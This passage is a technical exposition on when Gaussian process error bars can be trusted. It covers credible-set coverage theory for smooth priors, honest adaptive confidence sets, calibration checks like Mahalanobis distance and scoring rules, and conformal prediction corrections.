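A better kernel or fitting procedure raised coverage in many of these simulations, but the data limit what any procedure can achieve. Statisticians find this limit by treating the true function as fixed, so that only the measurement noise changes between repetitions, as in the first section's example with a single reading. In that example, coverage fell to 41% for an unlikely true value, and 100 readings of the same value would raise it to 94%. But a function has unlimited detail, and some of it is always too fine for the readings to reveal.

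### Splitting the function into waves

Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, worked out the consequences for a simple family of priors. They write the function as a sum of waves, each finer than the one before, with coefficients $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ The data give a noisy estimate of each coefficient:

$$Y_i = \theta_i + \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

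The $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. This is an idealised version of taking n evenly spaced readings with noise variance 1. The prior makes the coefficients independent, with mean zero and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$. The number α plays the part of ν in the Matérn family, whose spectral densities fall at the same rate. The posterior for each coefficient is normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{n\,Y_i}{n+i^{1+2\alpha}}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{n+i^{1+2\alpha}}$$

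For coarse waves, the posterior mean is close to the measured value. For fine waves, it is close to zero, and the posterior variance is close to the prior variance. With n = 10,000, the changeover comes near wave 100 for α = 1/2, wave 22 for α = 1 and wave 6 for α = 2.

The distance between two functions here is their root-mean-square difference. Averaged over the noise, the squared distance between the posterior mean and the true function is

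$$\sum_i \frac{n}{(n+i^{1+2\alpha})^2} + \sum_i \frac{i^{2+4\alpha}\,\theta_i^2}{(n+i^{1+2\alpha})^2}$$

The first sum is the effect of the noise. The second is the squared bias, which comes from pulling the coefficients towards zero and depends on the true function. The posterior variances don't depend on the true function, so their allowance for bias comes entirely from the prior.

Suppose the true function has smoothness 1, with $\theta_i^2 = i^{-3}$. The table compares the posterior mean's typical distance to a posterior draw, which is the uncertainty an analyst sees, with its typical distance to the true function.

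| Prior's α | Distance to a posterior draw, n = 10,000 | Distance to the true function, n = 10,000 | Distance to a posterior draw, n = 1,000,000 | Distance to the true function, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (too rough) | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 1 (right) | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 (too smooth) | 0.025 | 0.102 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

The prior that is too smooth (α = 2) gives the largest errors and the smallest uncertainty. The true function's squared coefficients after wave 6 add up to 0.0118, but this prior allows only 0.00014 for them. The mismatch grows with more data. The actual error is 4 times what the posterior implies at n = 10,000 and 10 times at n = 1,000,000.

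Knapik and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is general. They study credible balls, which contain every function within a certain distance of the posterior mean and hold 95% of the posterior probability. If the prior is rougher than the true function, the ball's coverage tends to 100% as n grows, and its radius is still of the right order of magnitude. If the prior is smoother, the coverage tends to zero for some true functions. If the prior and the true function are equally smooth, the coverage depends on the function.

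With a rough prior, coverage is 100% rather than 95%. Because many waves are involved, the posterior draws all lie at nearly the same distance from the posterior mean. The true function lies somewhat closer, for example at 0.089 instead of 0.125, so it is almost always inside the ball.

### An alarming result from 1993

Earlier, Cox had found that for almost every function drawn from the prior, no matter how large the sample gets, there are larger sample sizes at which the coverage of these balls is arbitrarily close to zero. This is consistent with the rule that intervals contain 95% of the functions drawn from the prior, because the 95% is an average over functions at one sample size, and coverage is low at different sample sizes for different functions.

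In the lecture *Confidence in Nonparametric Credible Sets?*, Van der Vaart (2012) explains Cox's result by the roughness of the draws. A prior with smoothness α produces functions whose smoothness is just short of α, so the prior is always slightly too smooth for its own draws. Multiplying the radius by the natural logarithm of n raises the coverage to 100% for almost every draw.

Plotted error bars are intervals at single inputs rather than balls, and they require an even rougher prior. Knapik and colleagues show that the threshold drops from α = β to α = β − 1/2, where β is the smoothness of the true function. It drops because β measures average smoothness over the whole region, and the function can be rougher by up to 1/2 at a particular input. Below the threshold, coverage is between 95% and 100%. Above it, there are again functions for which coverage tends to zero.

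### Bumps that the data cannot reveal

An analyst could always choose a very rough prior, but the intervals would be needlessly wide for smooth functions. Many methods that fit the smoothness to the data predict almost as well as if they knew it in advance. In general, though, fitting the smoothness can't give intervals that are both narrow and always reliable, as the example of a small bump shows.

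Suppose an analyst takes n readings with noise variance 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and the true function is zero everywhere. A second function is zero except for a bump of width w and height h around the input of interest. About nw readings fall within the bump's width, so their average has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nw}$. If h is no larger than that, the data look much the same under both functions. An interval that reliably contains h when the bump is present must therefore often contain h when the bump is absent. In that case it must also reliably contain zero, so it is often at least h wide.

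The function's smoothness limits the bump. If the function has smoothness β, a bump of width w can be about $w^{\beta}$ high. Setting this equal to $1/\sqrt{nw}$ gives a height of

$$h \approx n^{-\beta/(1+2\beta)}$$

This is also the best possible size of the prediction error for functions with smoothness β.

| Lowest smoothness that the analyst allows for | Height of the hidden bump, n = 10,000 | Height of the hidden bump, n = 1,000,000 |
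|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

These figures leave out constant factors, but the comparison between rows holds. With 10,000 readings, an analyst who knows the function has smoothness 2 can use an interval about 0.025 wide. An analyst who must allow for smoothness 1/2 needs an interval about 0.10 wide, even if the true smoothness is 2. That interval is 4 times as wide, and with a million readings the ratio rises to 8.

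This problem affects intervals but not predictions. A prediction that ignores a real bump is off by only h, and no method can do better for a function that rough. An interval has to allow for the bump even when there isn't one. Van der Vaart quotes a 2002 remark by Lucien Birgé that adaptive estimators do as well as possible but give no idea how far the estimate is from the truth.

Statisticians call a confidence set honest if, once n is large enough, its coverage is at least 95% for every function under consideration. They call it adaptive if its width shrinks at the best rate for the function's actual smoothness. In general, no set is both. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, trace this theorem to a 1997 paper by Low, with later versions by Cai and Low and others. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar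 functions* (2011) proves a stronger version for bands that must contain the whole curve: no adaptive band is valid for all functions, even if the sample size at which it becomes valid may depend on the function.

The argument does not involve a kernel or a prior, so the limit applies to any method that learns the smoothness from the readings, including fitting ν by marginal likelihood, averaging over ν, cross-validation and searching a large family of kernels. Nickl (2014) explains in his *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* that the limit arises because an honest adaptive set would amount to a test of whether the function is smooth, and no such test works for all functions.

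Credible balls can adapt to smoothness slightly more than intervals and bands can, because the analyst can detect that a function has some fine detail without finding out where it is. Honest balls can adapt to functions up to twice as smooth as the lowest smoothness allowed for. For example, an analyst who allows for smoothness 1 can get a ball of the best size for functions with smoothness up to 2. *Adaptive confidence sets in L^2* (Bull and Nickl, 2011) shows that going further requires ruling out rough functions that lie too close to smooth ones. Szabó and colleagues call even adaptation within the twofold range "somewhat theoretical", because the analyst must know the lowest smoothness and a limit on the function's size.

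### A function with gaps

Szabó and colleagues looked for the functions on which fitting the smoothness fails. They used the same priors as Knapik and colleagues, but chose α by maximising the marginal likelihood and multiplied the ball's radius by a constant L.

Their counterexample has coefficients that shrink at a steady rate, except for long runs of zeros. The data determine the coefficients only up to a certain wave, which depends on n. If that wave is at the end of a run of zeros, the function appears to have no fine detail, so the fitted α is large and the ball is too small. The finer waves after the run then put the true function far outside the ball. Along a sequence of ever larger sample sizes, coverage tends to zero.

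They also simulated a function of this kind, with a coefficient of 8 on wave 1, 2 on wave 3 and −2 on wave 50. All the other coefficients were zero, except in blocks that start beyond wave 10¹⁹. The data recorded the function's running integral, and integration divides the coefficient of wave 50 by about 156, so that wave stays below the noise until n reaches about 6,000. Until then, the data show only two slow waves, and the function appears very smooth. At some sample sizes, the posterior mean was far from the truth and the credible set was very narrow.

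To exclude such functions, Szabó and colleagues introduce the "polished tail" condition. A function satisfies it if there are constants L₀, N₀ and ρ such that, for every N ≥ N₀,

$$\theta_N^2+\theta_{N+1}^2+\theta_{N+2}^2+\cdots \;\le\; L_0\left(\theta_N^2+\theta_{N+1}^2+\cdots+\theta_{\rho N}^2\right)$$

The block of waves just after wave N must therefore hold at least a fixed fraction of all the detail from N onwards. If ρ = 2, for example, the waves from 1,000 to 2,000 must hold at least a fraction 1/L₀ of all the detail from wave 1,000 onwards. The simulated function fails this condition for any choice of constants, because its blocks of waves go on forever with ever longer gaps between them. When N is at the start of a long enough gap, the block just after N holds no detail, but later waves do. A function made of finitely many waves meets the condition if N₀ is large enough, but we learn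 little from the theory about sample sizes too small to reveal the waves beyond the gap.

Szabó and colleagues prove that with a large enough L, the credible ball's coverage tends to 100% for all functions with polished tails at once, while its radius shrinks at about the best rate for each function's smoothness. In a 2015 rejoinder to discussions of their paper, they add that averaging over α instead of maximising gives the same coverage for these functions but also fails for some others.

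### Can anyone check the condition?

Szabó and colleagues argue that functions without polished tails are rare. Assuming polished tails hardly makes estimation easier, so the condition doesn't remove the difficult cases. Almost every draw from any of their priors also satisfies it, so anyone who believes one of those priors has already accepted the condition.

They also acknowledge that an arbitrarily small change to any function's finest waves can turn it into one that the credible ball fails to cover. The reverse is also true. Noisy data can't distinguish two functions this close together, so no data set can confirm that a function has a polished tail. Szabó and colleagues accept that every such credible set extrapolates to features not visible in the data, and that honest statements about these features require prior assumptions.

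The constants also matter. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (2018) studies a related condition for bands, self-similarity, which requires a function to have a similar amount of detail, relative to its smoothness, at every scale. The paper proves that the analyst must specify the constant in this condition, and that its effect on the band's width doesn't disappear with more data. An analyst who relaxes the constant as data accumulate gets bands that shrink more slowly. Nickl makes a similar practical objection, that the theorem guarantees a suitable factor L exists but the analyst doesn't know its value.

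Nickl also shows that the polished tail condition is stricter than necessary for honest adaptive balls. It requires some detail in every block from wave N to wave ρN, but such balls also exist under a condition with much wider blocks. For a function with smoothness 1, a block could run from wave 631 to wave 10,000. The wider blocks allow more functions, but the analyst still can't check whether the true function is one of them.

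Rousseau and Castillo, two other discussants, objected that the condition depends on the choice of waves, so a function can meet it with one set and fail it with another. Szabó and colleagues replied that whether a function behaves well depends on the method, and that the prior already uses the same waves. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that an analyst must consider the kernel as well as general knowledge about the function to judge whether the condition holds. Van der Vaart had said in his lecture that "we must either undersmooth or believe the fine details of our prior".

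### Fitting the squared exponential kernel

With the squared exponential kernel, fitting fails even for functions that satisfy these conditions. Hadji and Szabó (2021), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, study a close approximation to this kernel, in which the coefficients have variance

$$\frac{1}{a}\,e^{-i/a}$$

A larger a means a shorter lengthscale. They either fit a by marginal likelihood or average over it with a hyperprior, and keep the amplitude fixed.

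Every squared coefficient of their true functions lies between two fixed multiples of $i^{-1-2\beta}$, so there are no gaps. They prove that the coverage of the 95% credible ball still tends to zero for all of these functions, under both ways of handling $a$. Enlarging the radius doesn't help unless the factor grows at least as fast as √(log n).

The complexity term of the marginal likelihood causes the overconfidence. With a Matérn-type prior, the penalty for fitting one more wave is about the same however many readings there are. With the squared exponential, the prior variances of the fitted waves span a huge range, and the penalty for one more wave grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of readings. The fit therefore leaves out waves whose squared coefficients exceed the noise variance 1/n by a factor of the order of log n. Together, the omitted waves produce a squared bias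 about log n times the squared radius, so the error is about √(log n) times the radius, apart from constants. The factor √(log n) is 2.6 for 1,000 readings and 3.7 for a million, and it keeps growing slowly as n increases.

Intervals can be both narrow and reliable if the function is analytic, with coefficients that shrink exponentially. Hadji and Szabó prove that multiplying the radius by a constant factor then gives coverage tending to 100%, with a radius close to the best possible.

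They offer two repairs for other functions:

- Multiply the radius by a constant times (log n)^{3/2}. The ball then covers every function with a polished tail, but the factor is about 18 for 1,000 readings, before the unknown constant.
- Multiply the fitted a by log n, which shortens the lengthscale. With a constant factor on the radius, the ball then covers the regular functions described above.

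Hadji and Szabó recommend the second repair, because practitioners would rightly hesitate to inflate their error bars by an artificial factor.

### The repairs and Matérn kernels in practice

They compared these options on simulated data, with readings at random inputs between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, which the model had to estimate. The true function's coefficients were $i^{-3/2}\cos(i)$. Here they multiplied the radius by log n instead of (log n)^{3/2}. For three inputs, the table gives the share of 100 repetitions, each with 1,000 readings, in which the 95% interval contained the true value.

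| Method | x = 0.25 | x = 0.3188 (the peak) | x = 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, fitted a | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Same, radius multiplied by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Same, a multiplied by log n | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |
| Matérn, fitted smoothness | 100% | 51% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Matérn, smoothness 10, fitted lengthscale | 100% | 47% | 100% | 0.26 |

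At x = 0.25, the ordinary squared exponential fit had 84% coverage with 100 readings, and more data made it worse. Rivera's simulations with two inputs, which also fitted the amplitude, showed similar overconfidence for rough functions, so the fixed amplitude is probably not the cause.

At the peak, only the inflated intervals were reliable, and they were about seven times as wide as the originals. The function has a sharp cusp there because the waves line up near x = 0.318. Its smoothness is only 1/2 at that point, compared with an average of 1. This is the loss of 1/2 that Knapik and colleagues describe for single inputs. A method that fits one smoothness for the whole function cannot allow for this loss, and the Matérn kernels missed the peak about half the time. However, when the smoothness was fitted, their coverage there improved from 12% with 100 readings to 51% with 1,000.

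The Matérn kernel with smoothness 10 did about as well as the one with fitted smoothness, although it assumes a much smoother function than the true one. Fitting the lengthscale made up for most of this mismatch. This is consistent with the explanation that the squared exponential fails because its prior variances shrink exponentially, not simply because its functions have many derivatives. The comparison covers only one function, and the theorems are about balls rather than intervals at single inputs, so the exact percentages don't carry over to other problems.

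Hadji and Szabó's main reservation about Matérn kernels is the computing time. With 10,000 readings, their program took 25 minutes for the squared exponential, 2.8 hours for the Matérn kernel with smoothness 10 and 3.8 hours when it fitted the smoothness. Matérn kernels with smoothness ν = 3/2 or 5/2 have short formulas that take little longer to compute than the squared exponential, so an analyst who fixes ν at one of these values can avoid most of the extra time.

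## How can one check whether the error bars are right?

No method can guarantee narrow and reliable intervals for every function, but an analyst can test one model on one function. The usual test is to hold back some measurements, fit the model to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-back values. Many analysts report only the mean squared error of this comparison, which does not involve the model's variances and so cannot validate them, as the earlier amplitude example showed.

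For example, Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, fitted a Gaussian process to 150 noise-free values of the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test function, and checked it on 1,500 other values. The hyperparameters with the highest marginal likelihood gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated error bars.

The error bars have to be tested on new values. With noise-free data, the interval at each measured input has zero width and sits exactly at the measured value, so coverage there is 100% for every kernel. Leaving out one measurement at a time avoids this, but Pion and Vazquez warn that reusing the data introduces other biases, and they recommend a separate test set.

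### Counting the values inside the intervals

The simplest check is to measure the share of held-back values that lie inside their 95% intervals. Repeating this at other levels, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, gives a curve of actual against stated coverage. The curve follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated, runs below it if the intervals are too narrow, and runs above it if they are too wide. Nuclear physicists call this a "weather plot", according to *Assessing Correlated Truncation Errors in Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials* (2024). Some analysts reduce the curve to its average distance from the diagonal, but *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process regression for noisy outputs and non-nested experimental designs* (2025) points out that this number does not show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide.

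If the held-back values are noisy, each interval has to account for the noise variance. An inflated noise estimate can then hide a poor fit, as in the earlier example of a trend and a ripple.

Chance also moves the curve. With 20 independent test values and a correct model, all 20 lie inside their 95% intervals 36% of the time, and 17 or fewer do so 8% of the time. Checking many levels adds more chances of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag a correct model 40% of the time. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which treats the curve as a whole. With m independent test values and a 5% false alarm rate, the model fails if the curve is anywhere further from the diagonal than

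$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}$$

For 100 test values, this is about 0.14.

Errors at neighbouring inputs are usually not independent in a Gaussian process, which affects how much the share of test values inside the error bars should vary. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, estimate this variation for emulators, which are fast statistical substitutes for slow simulation programs. They draw many sets of test values from the model's joint distribution and calculate the share inside the error bars for each set. In one example with 25 test values, the standard deviation of the share was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for independent values.

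### Standardised residuals

Counting ignores how far a value lies inside or outside its interval. A standardised residual is the prediction error divided by the standard deviation that the model gave it:

$$z_i = \frac{y_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sqrt{v(x_i)+\sigma^2}}$$

If the model is right, these residuals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their squares should average about 1. A larger average means the error bars are too narrow. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) also reports the median of the squares. The paper gives 1 as the target for both, but the median of a squared standard normal variable is about 0.45. Comparing the two is useful because a few extreme errors raise the average much more than the median.

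Plotting the residuals against the inputs can suggest why the error bars are wrong. Bastos and O'Hagan take large residuals of the same sign in one part of the input space as a sign of a poor prior mean. Large residuals close to the training data suggest that the lengthscale is too long, because predictions depend too heavily on nearby points. Large residuals without any pattern may mean that the amplitude is too small.

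### The Mahalanobis distance

Each residual can look normal on its own even when the combination is practically impossible under the model. Suppose a model predicts two nearby values whose errors have a correlation of 0.9. If both values turn out one standard deviation above their predictions, the errors are consistent with the model. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, each still lies well inside its interval, but the difference between the two values is much further from the predicted difference than is plausible under the model.

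The Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. If **y** is now the list of m test values, **μ** the list of predictions and C the covariance matrix that the model gives their errors, it is

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}C^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

For a correct model with known hyperparameters, D² has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, so its mean is m and its standard deviation is √(2m). In the example with two values, D² is 1.05 when the errors have the same sign and 20 when they have opposite signs. A correct model would give 20 or more about once in 22,000 cases. If the analyst has estimated the amplitude from the training data, Bastos and O'Hagan use a scaled F distribution instead, which allows larger values of D² when there are few training points.

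In the earlier example from Graziani and Ngom, the total of 129 is this distance for a squared exponential model whose predictions on 80 test points looked adequate by eye. They also fitted two Matérn kernels to the same data.

| Kernel of the fitted model | D² (about 80 expected) | Probability of a value at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 129 | 0.00043 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 85.8 | 0.31 |
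| Matérn, ν = 3/2 (correct) | 80.7 | 0.46 |

The test clearly rejects the squared exponential but does not distinguish between the other two kernels. An analyst could use either, even though their error bars can differ by nearly a third in a gap between measurements, as in the earlier example with two measurements. Real data seldom come from a Gaussian process, so Graziani and Ngom accept this limitation and aim to reject clearly bad models rather than find the true one.

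Bastos and O'Hagan found a case in which only the Mahalanobis distance revealed the problem. They fitted a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel to 20 values of a function with two inputs and tested it on 25 more. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25, and the squared standardised residuals added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25. But the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², was 70.4, against an expected 25 with a standard deviation of 12.4.

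Very smooth kernels can make the distance unreliable, because C may be too close to singular for a computer to invert accurately. *Interpolating between small- and large-$g$ expansions using Bayesian Model Mixing* (2022) reports enormous distances for a squared exponential kernel on only three test points and attributes them to this problem. A Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 gave normal values.

### Turning errors into probabilities

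A reasonable total can still combine errors that are too large with others that are too small. To detect this, Graziani and Ngom transform the correlated errors into independent ones. The eigenvectors of C give m weighted sums of the errors that are uncorrelated under the model. Dividing each sum by its standard deviation gives numbers $e_1,\ldots,e_m$, which should be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their squares add up to D². Each is then converted into the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds it:

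$$p_k = 1-\Phi(e_k)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the model is right, the $p_k$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up near both ends, the error bars are too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, the error bars are too wide.

Graziani and Ngom measure the departure from an even spread by fitting a Beta distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, a and b. The curve is flat when both equal 1 and rises at both ends when both are below 1. For the squared exponential kernel, the best fit was a = 0.63 and b = 0.76, and the flat curve lay outside the region holding 99.98% of the posterior probability for a and b. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the best fit was a = 0.94 and b = 0.95, and the flat curve was well within the plausible range.

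Eigenvectors mix all the test points, so a large $e_k$ may not show where the model fails. Bastos and O'Hagan prefer to remove the correlations with the pivoted Cholesky decomposition. It starts with the test point that has the largest variance, then repeatedly takes the point with the largest variance given those already chosen. Each transformed error then belongs to one test point. Large errors early in the sequence suggest a wrong amplitude, and late ones suggest a wrong lengthscale or form of kernel.

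In Bastos and O'Hagan's example with two inputs, the two large errors came late, at points where the first input was below 0.2. They refitted the model with the old test points and five new values. The lengthscale for the first input fell by about a quarter, and the amplitude rose by about half. On 30 fresh test points, D² was 51, against an expected 30 with a standard deviation of 10, so the model had improved but was still not quite right.

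A failed test does not prove that the kernel is at fault. Bastos and O'Hagan's second example was a simulator of the light reflected by a plant canopy, with five inputs, 150 training runs and 100 test runs. Only 80% of the test values lay inside their 95% intervals, and D² was 750 when about 100 was expected. The residual plots showed that the output behaved differently when the fifth input was in the upper half of its range. Bastos and O'Hagan kept the form of the kernel but took the logarithm of the output, gave the prior mean a curved trend in that input and moved half of the test runs into the training data. On the remaining 50 runs, coverage was 94% and D² was 64, within about one standard deviation of the expected 50.

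### Scoring rules

A model can pass calibration checks and still be useless. Pion and Vazquez construct an example with a function that equals a constant c everywhere between x = 0 and x = 1. The model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x), which ranges from minus infinity to infinity. The predicted probability of a value below c is 1 − x, so these probabilities are uniform over evenly spread inputs. The intervals therefore have the right coverage at every level, although the predictions make no sense. A milder case appears in *Supervised Distributional Reduction via Optimal Transport and Dependence Maximization* (2026), where the Gaussian process method with the smallest calibration error on every data set also gave the least informative predictions.

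Proper scoring rules reward calibration and narrowness together. A scoring rule gives a number to a predicted distribution and the value that occurred, and it is proper if no other prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution. Two rules are common for Gaussian processes, and lower scores are better for both:

- The log score is minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the observed value. For a normal prediction it is ½ log(2πv) + (y − μ)²/(2v), where v is the predicted variance. The first term penalises wide error bars and the second penalises errors that are large for their width.
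- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the integral of the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value. If the model predicts a single number without any uncertainty, the score is the absolute error.

The rules treat narrow and wide error bars differently. Suppose the predictions are right on average, the errors are normally distributed, and only the model's standard deviation is wrong.

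| Model's standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals | Rise in the expected log score | Rise in the expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 67% | 0.81 | 8% |
| Correct | 95% | none | none |
| Twice the true value | 99.99% | 0.32 | 16% |

The log score penalises overconfidence more, while the CRPS penalises excess width more. An analyst who compares kernels by CRPS alone might therefore overlook intervals that miss a third of the time, because the score is only 8% worse. Scores also show only which of two kernels did better on the same test values, and both could be poor.

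### An algorithm that checks its own kernel

Wrong error bars can waste experiments when an algorithm uses them to decide what to measure. Graziani and Ngom's *Targeted Adaptive Design* (2022) describes a method for finding the settings of a manufacturing process that give a product with specified features. At each step, a Gaussian process predicts the features at untried settings, and the algorithm chooses the next measurements to maximize the model's confidence that some setting reaches the target.

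On artificial problems with a known answer, early versions proposed settings that approached the solution and then circled it for many iterations. Graziani and Ngom calculated the Mahalanobis distance for each new batch of measurements and converted it into a probability. With correct error bars, these probabilities would have been uniformly distributed, but in a run that took 136 iterations they clustered near 0 and 1. The errors were much too large for the error bars in some batches and much too small in others.

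They then made the algorithm run this check itself. After repeated failures, it adds another term to the kernel, refits the hyperparameters and resumes the search. With this change, it reached the target in 18 iterations. This is one reported comparison on an artificial problem, so the saving could be quite different elsewhere. The check needed no extra measurements, because each new batch tested the model used to choose it.

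### Errors that cancel

Average coverage can be right even when the error bars are wrong almost everywhere. If 95% intervals contain every value in one half of the region and 90% in the other half, overall coverage is still exactly 95%. Valentin considers the worst case for safety to be a model that is overconfident where it reports low uncertainty and too cautious elsewhere. One can detect such errors by sorting the test points by predicted variance, dividing them into three to ten groups and checking coverage in each. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) likewise recommends checking coverage separately under different conditions, such as different noise levels.

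The standard checks for emulators can miss such errors. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) uses a simulator whose noise standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 1 across the input range. The checks that Bastos and O'Hagan designed for simulators without noise generally failed to detect a bad emulator of this simulator.

### Too few test points, or too many

Suppose the error bars are 20% too narrow, so that the 95% intervals contain 88% of the values. With 20 independent test values and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, counting the values inside the intervals would detect this only about 20% of the time. A test based on the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the size of each error, would detect it about 45% of the time. With 200 test values, counting would detect it about 96% of the time, but when each value requires a long simulation, few analysts can set aside 200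 for testing.

Very large test sets make the test too sensitive. With 10,000 independent values, 95% intervals with a true coverage of 94% would usually fail, although few users would care about the difference. Valentin therefore suggests setting a tolerance in advance, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points, and for safety-critical uses rejecting only overconfident models. Bastos and O'Hagan think that a model with very small error bars may be good enough even if it fails the tests, because its errors may be too small to matter.

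### Places without data

Every check applies only to inputs like those in the test set. Bastos and O'Hagan advise spreading the test points over the whole region where the model will be used. Graziani and Ngom add that widely spaced test points can confirm predictions of slow variation but may not confirm those of finer detail between the points.

No test can confirm the interval at one particular input, because coverage for a noise-free function must be counted over many inputs. Pion and Vazquez note that a single value cannot refute the interval either, because a normal distribution gives every value nonzero density.

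One can check error bars only where there are measurements to compare with the predictions. In the earlier example of the pipe, the engineer could hold back some of the readings from before the valve opens, and all of them would lie inside their intervals. But this would be true whatever the flow did afterwards.

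## Can the error bars be corrected without knowing the right kernel?

An analyst whose model fails these checks may have no better kernel to switch to. The analyst can still correct the error bars by rescaling them using the model's prediction errors, replacing them with a bound that holds for a whole class of functions, or reporting the range of results from several kernels.

### Conformal prediction

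Conformal prediction builds an interval from the errors that a model makes on known data. Rivera's correction also used such errors, but conformal prediction comes with a guarantee that does not depend on the kernel. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, worked out an efficient version for Gaussian processes. To predict a new measurement at the 95% level, the computer does the following:

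1. It guesses a value for the new measurement and adds it to the n real ones.
2. It predicts each of the n + 1 values from the other n.
3. It gives each value a score, which is the size of its prediction error divided by the predicted standard deviation.
4. It finds the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the score of the guess, counting the guess itself.
5. It keeps the guess if this share is above 5%. The interval consists of all the guesses that it keeps.

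The share can change only at guesses where two scores cross. Each prediction error changes linearly with the guess, so this happens at most twice per measurement, and the computer does not have to try every number.

The guarantee requires the measurements and the new value to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If they are, the score of a guess equal to the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The share for that guess is therefore 5% or less with probability at most 5%, and the interval misses the true value only in that case.

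A poor kernel makes the scores larger or less even, which usually widens the interval but does not affect the guarantee. A wrong amplitude has no effect if the noise variance is wrong by the same factor. For example, multiplying both by 100 divides every score by 10, so the ranks and the interval stay the same.

The method needs at least 19 measurements to give a finite 95% interval, and at least 99 to give a finite 99% interval. With 18 measurements, even the largest score has a share of 1/19, or 5.3%, which is more than the 5% cutoff, so the computer keeps every guess and the 95% interval is infinite.

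Papadopoulos compared ordinary and conformal intervals on several standard data sets, fitting the hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. The table shows results with the squared exponential kernel for house prices in 506 areas of Boston and the performance of 209 computer processors.

| Data and stated coverage | Ordinary intervals: missed | Average width | Conformal intervals: missed | Average width |
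|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 90% | 8.0% | 9.2 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| House prices, 95% | 5.0% | 11.0 | 4.9% | 11.1 |
| House prices, 99% | 2.7% | 14.5 | 0.9% | 19.8 |
| Processors, 90% | 12.6% | 109 | 11.0% | 110 |
| Processors, 95% | 9.3% | 130 | 5.2% | 165 |
| Processors, 99% | 5.6% | 170 | 1.1% | 253 |

For the house prices, the ordinary 90% intervals were too wide and the 99% intervals too narrow, so changing the amplitude could not have corrected both. The prediction errors included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and the conformal intervals adjusted for this.

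The kernel still affected the width of the conformal intervals. For the processors, Papadopoulos tried five kernels, and the 95% conformal intervals missed between 4.8% and 5.4% of the values with each one, but the widest intervals were 15% wider than the narrowest. When the model was exactly right and had 500 readings, conformal intervals were no wider than ordinary ones.

Conformal prediction gives intervals for the next measurement, not for the function's value. It would therefore not correct the function's intervals in the earlier example of a trend and a ripple, where only the intervals for new measurements were reliable.

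### Fitted hyperparameters

The guarantee also assumes that the analyst chose the hyperparameters without using the n measurements. Pion and Vazquez explain that fitting the hyperparameters to those measurements, as Papadopoulos did, breaks the symmetry between the measurements and the new value. They tested several methods on noise-free functions to see how much this matters.

One of the methods, CPS-GP, keeps the sign of each standardised error. For every candidate value, it calculates the share of these signed errors that fall below the candidate's own. These shares form a complete predicted distribution, from which the analyst can read off an interval at any level. The distribution rises in steps, which makes it awkward for optimisation programs that need a smooth formula.

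Their other method, BCR-GP, gives a smooth distribution but has no guarantee. It keeps the posterior mean and fits a bell-shaped curve with adjustable width and tails to the standardised leave-one-out errors. Because a few dozen errors do not determine the curve exactly, it computes a posterior distribution over possible curves and picks a fairly wide one. A tolerance δ sets the width, so that with δ = 0.1, only a tenth of the posterior probability belongs to curves with a larger variance.

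The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over 100 data sets, for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and 20 measurements per input variable.

| Test function (number of inputs) | Ordinary intervals | Papadopoulos's method | CPS-GP | BCR-GP, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price (2) | 88% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Rosenbrock (6) | 91% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Dixon–Price (4) | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
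| Ackley (4) | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Hartmann (3) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Branin (2) | 100% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

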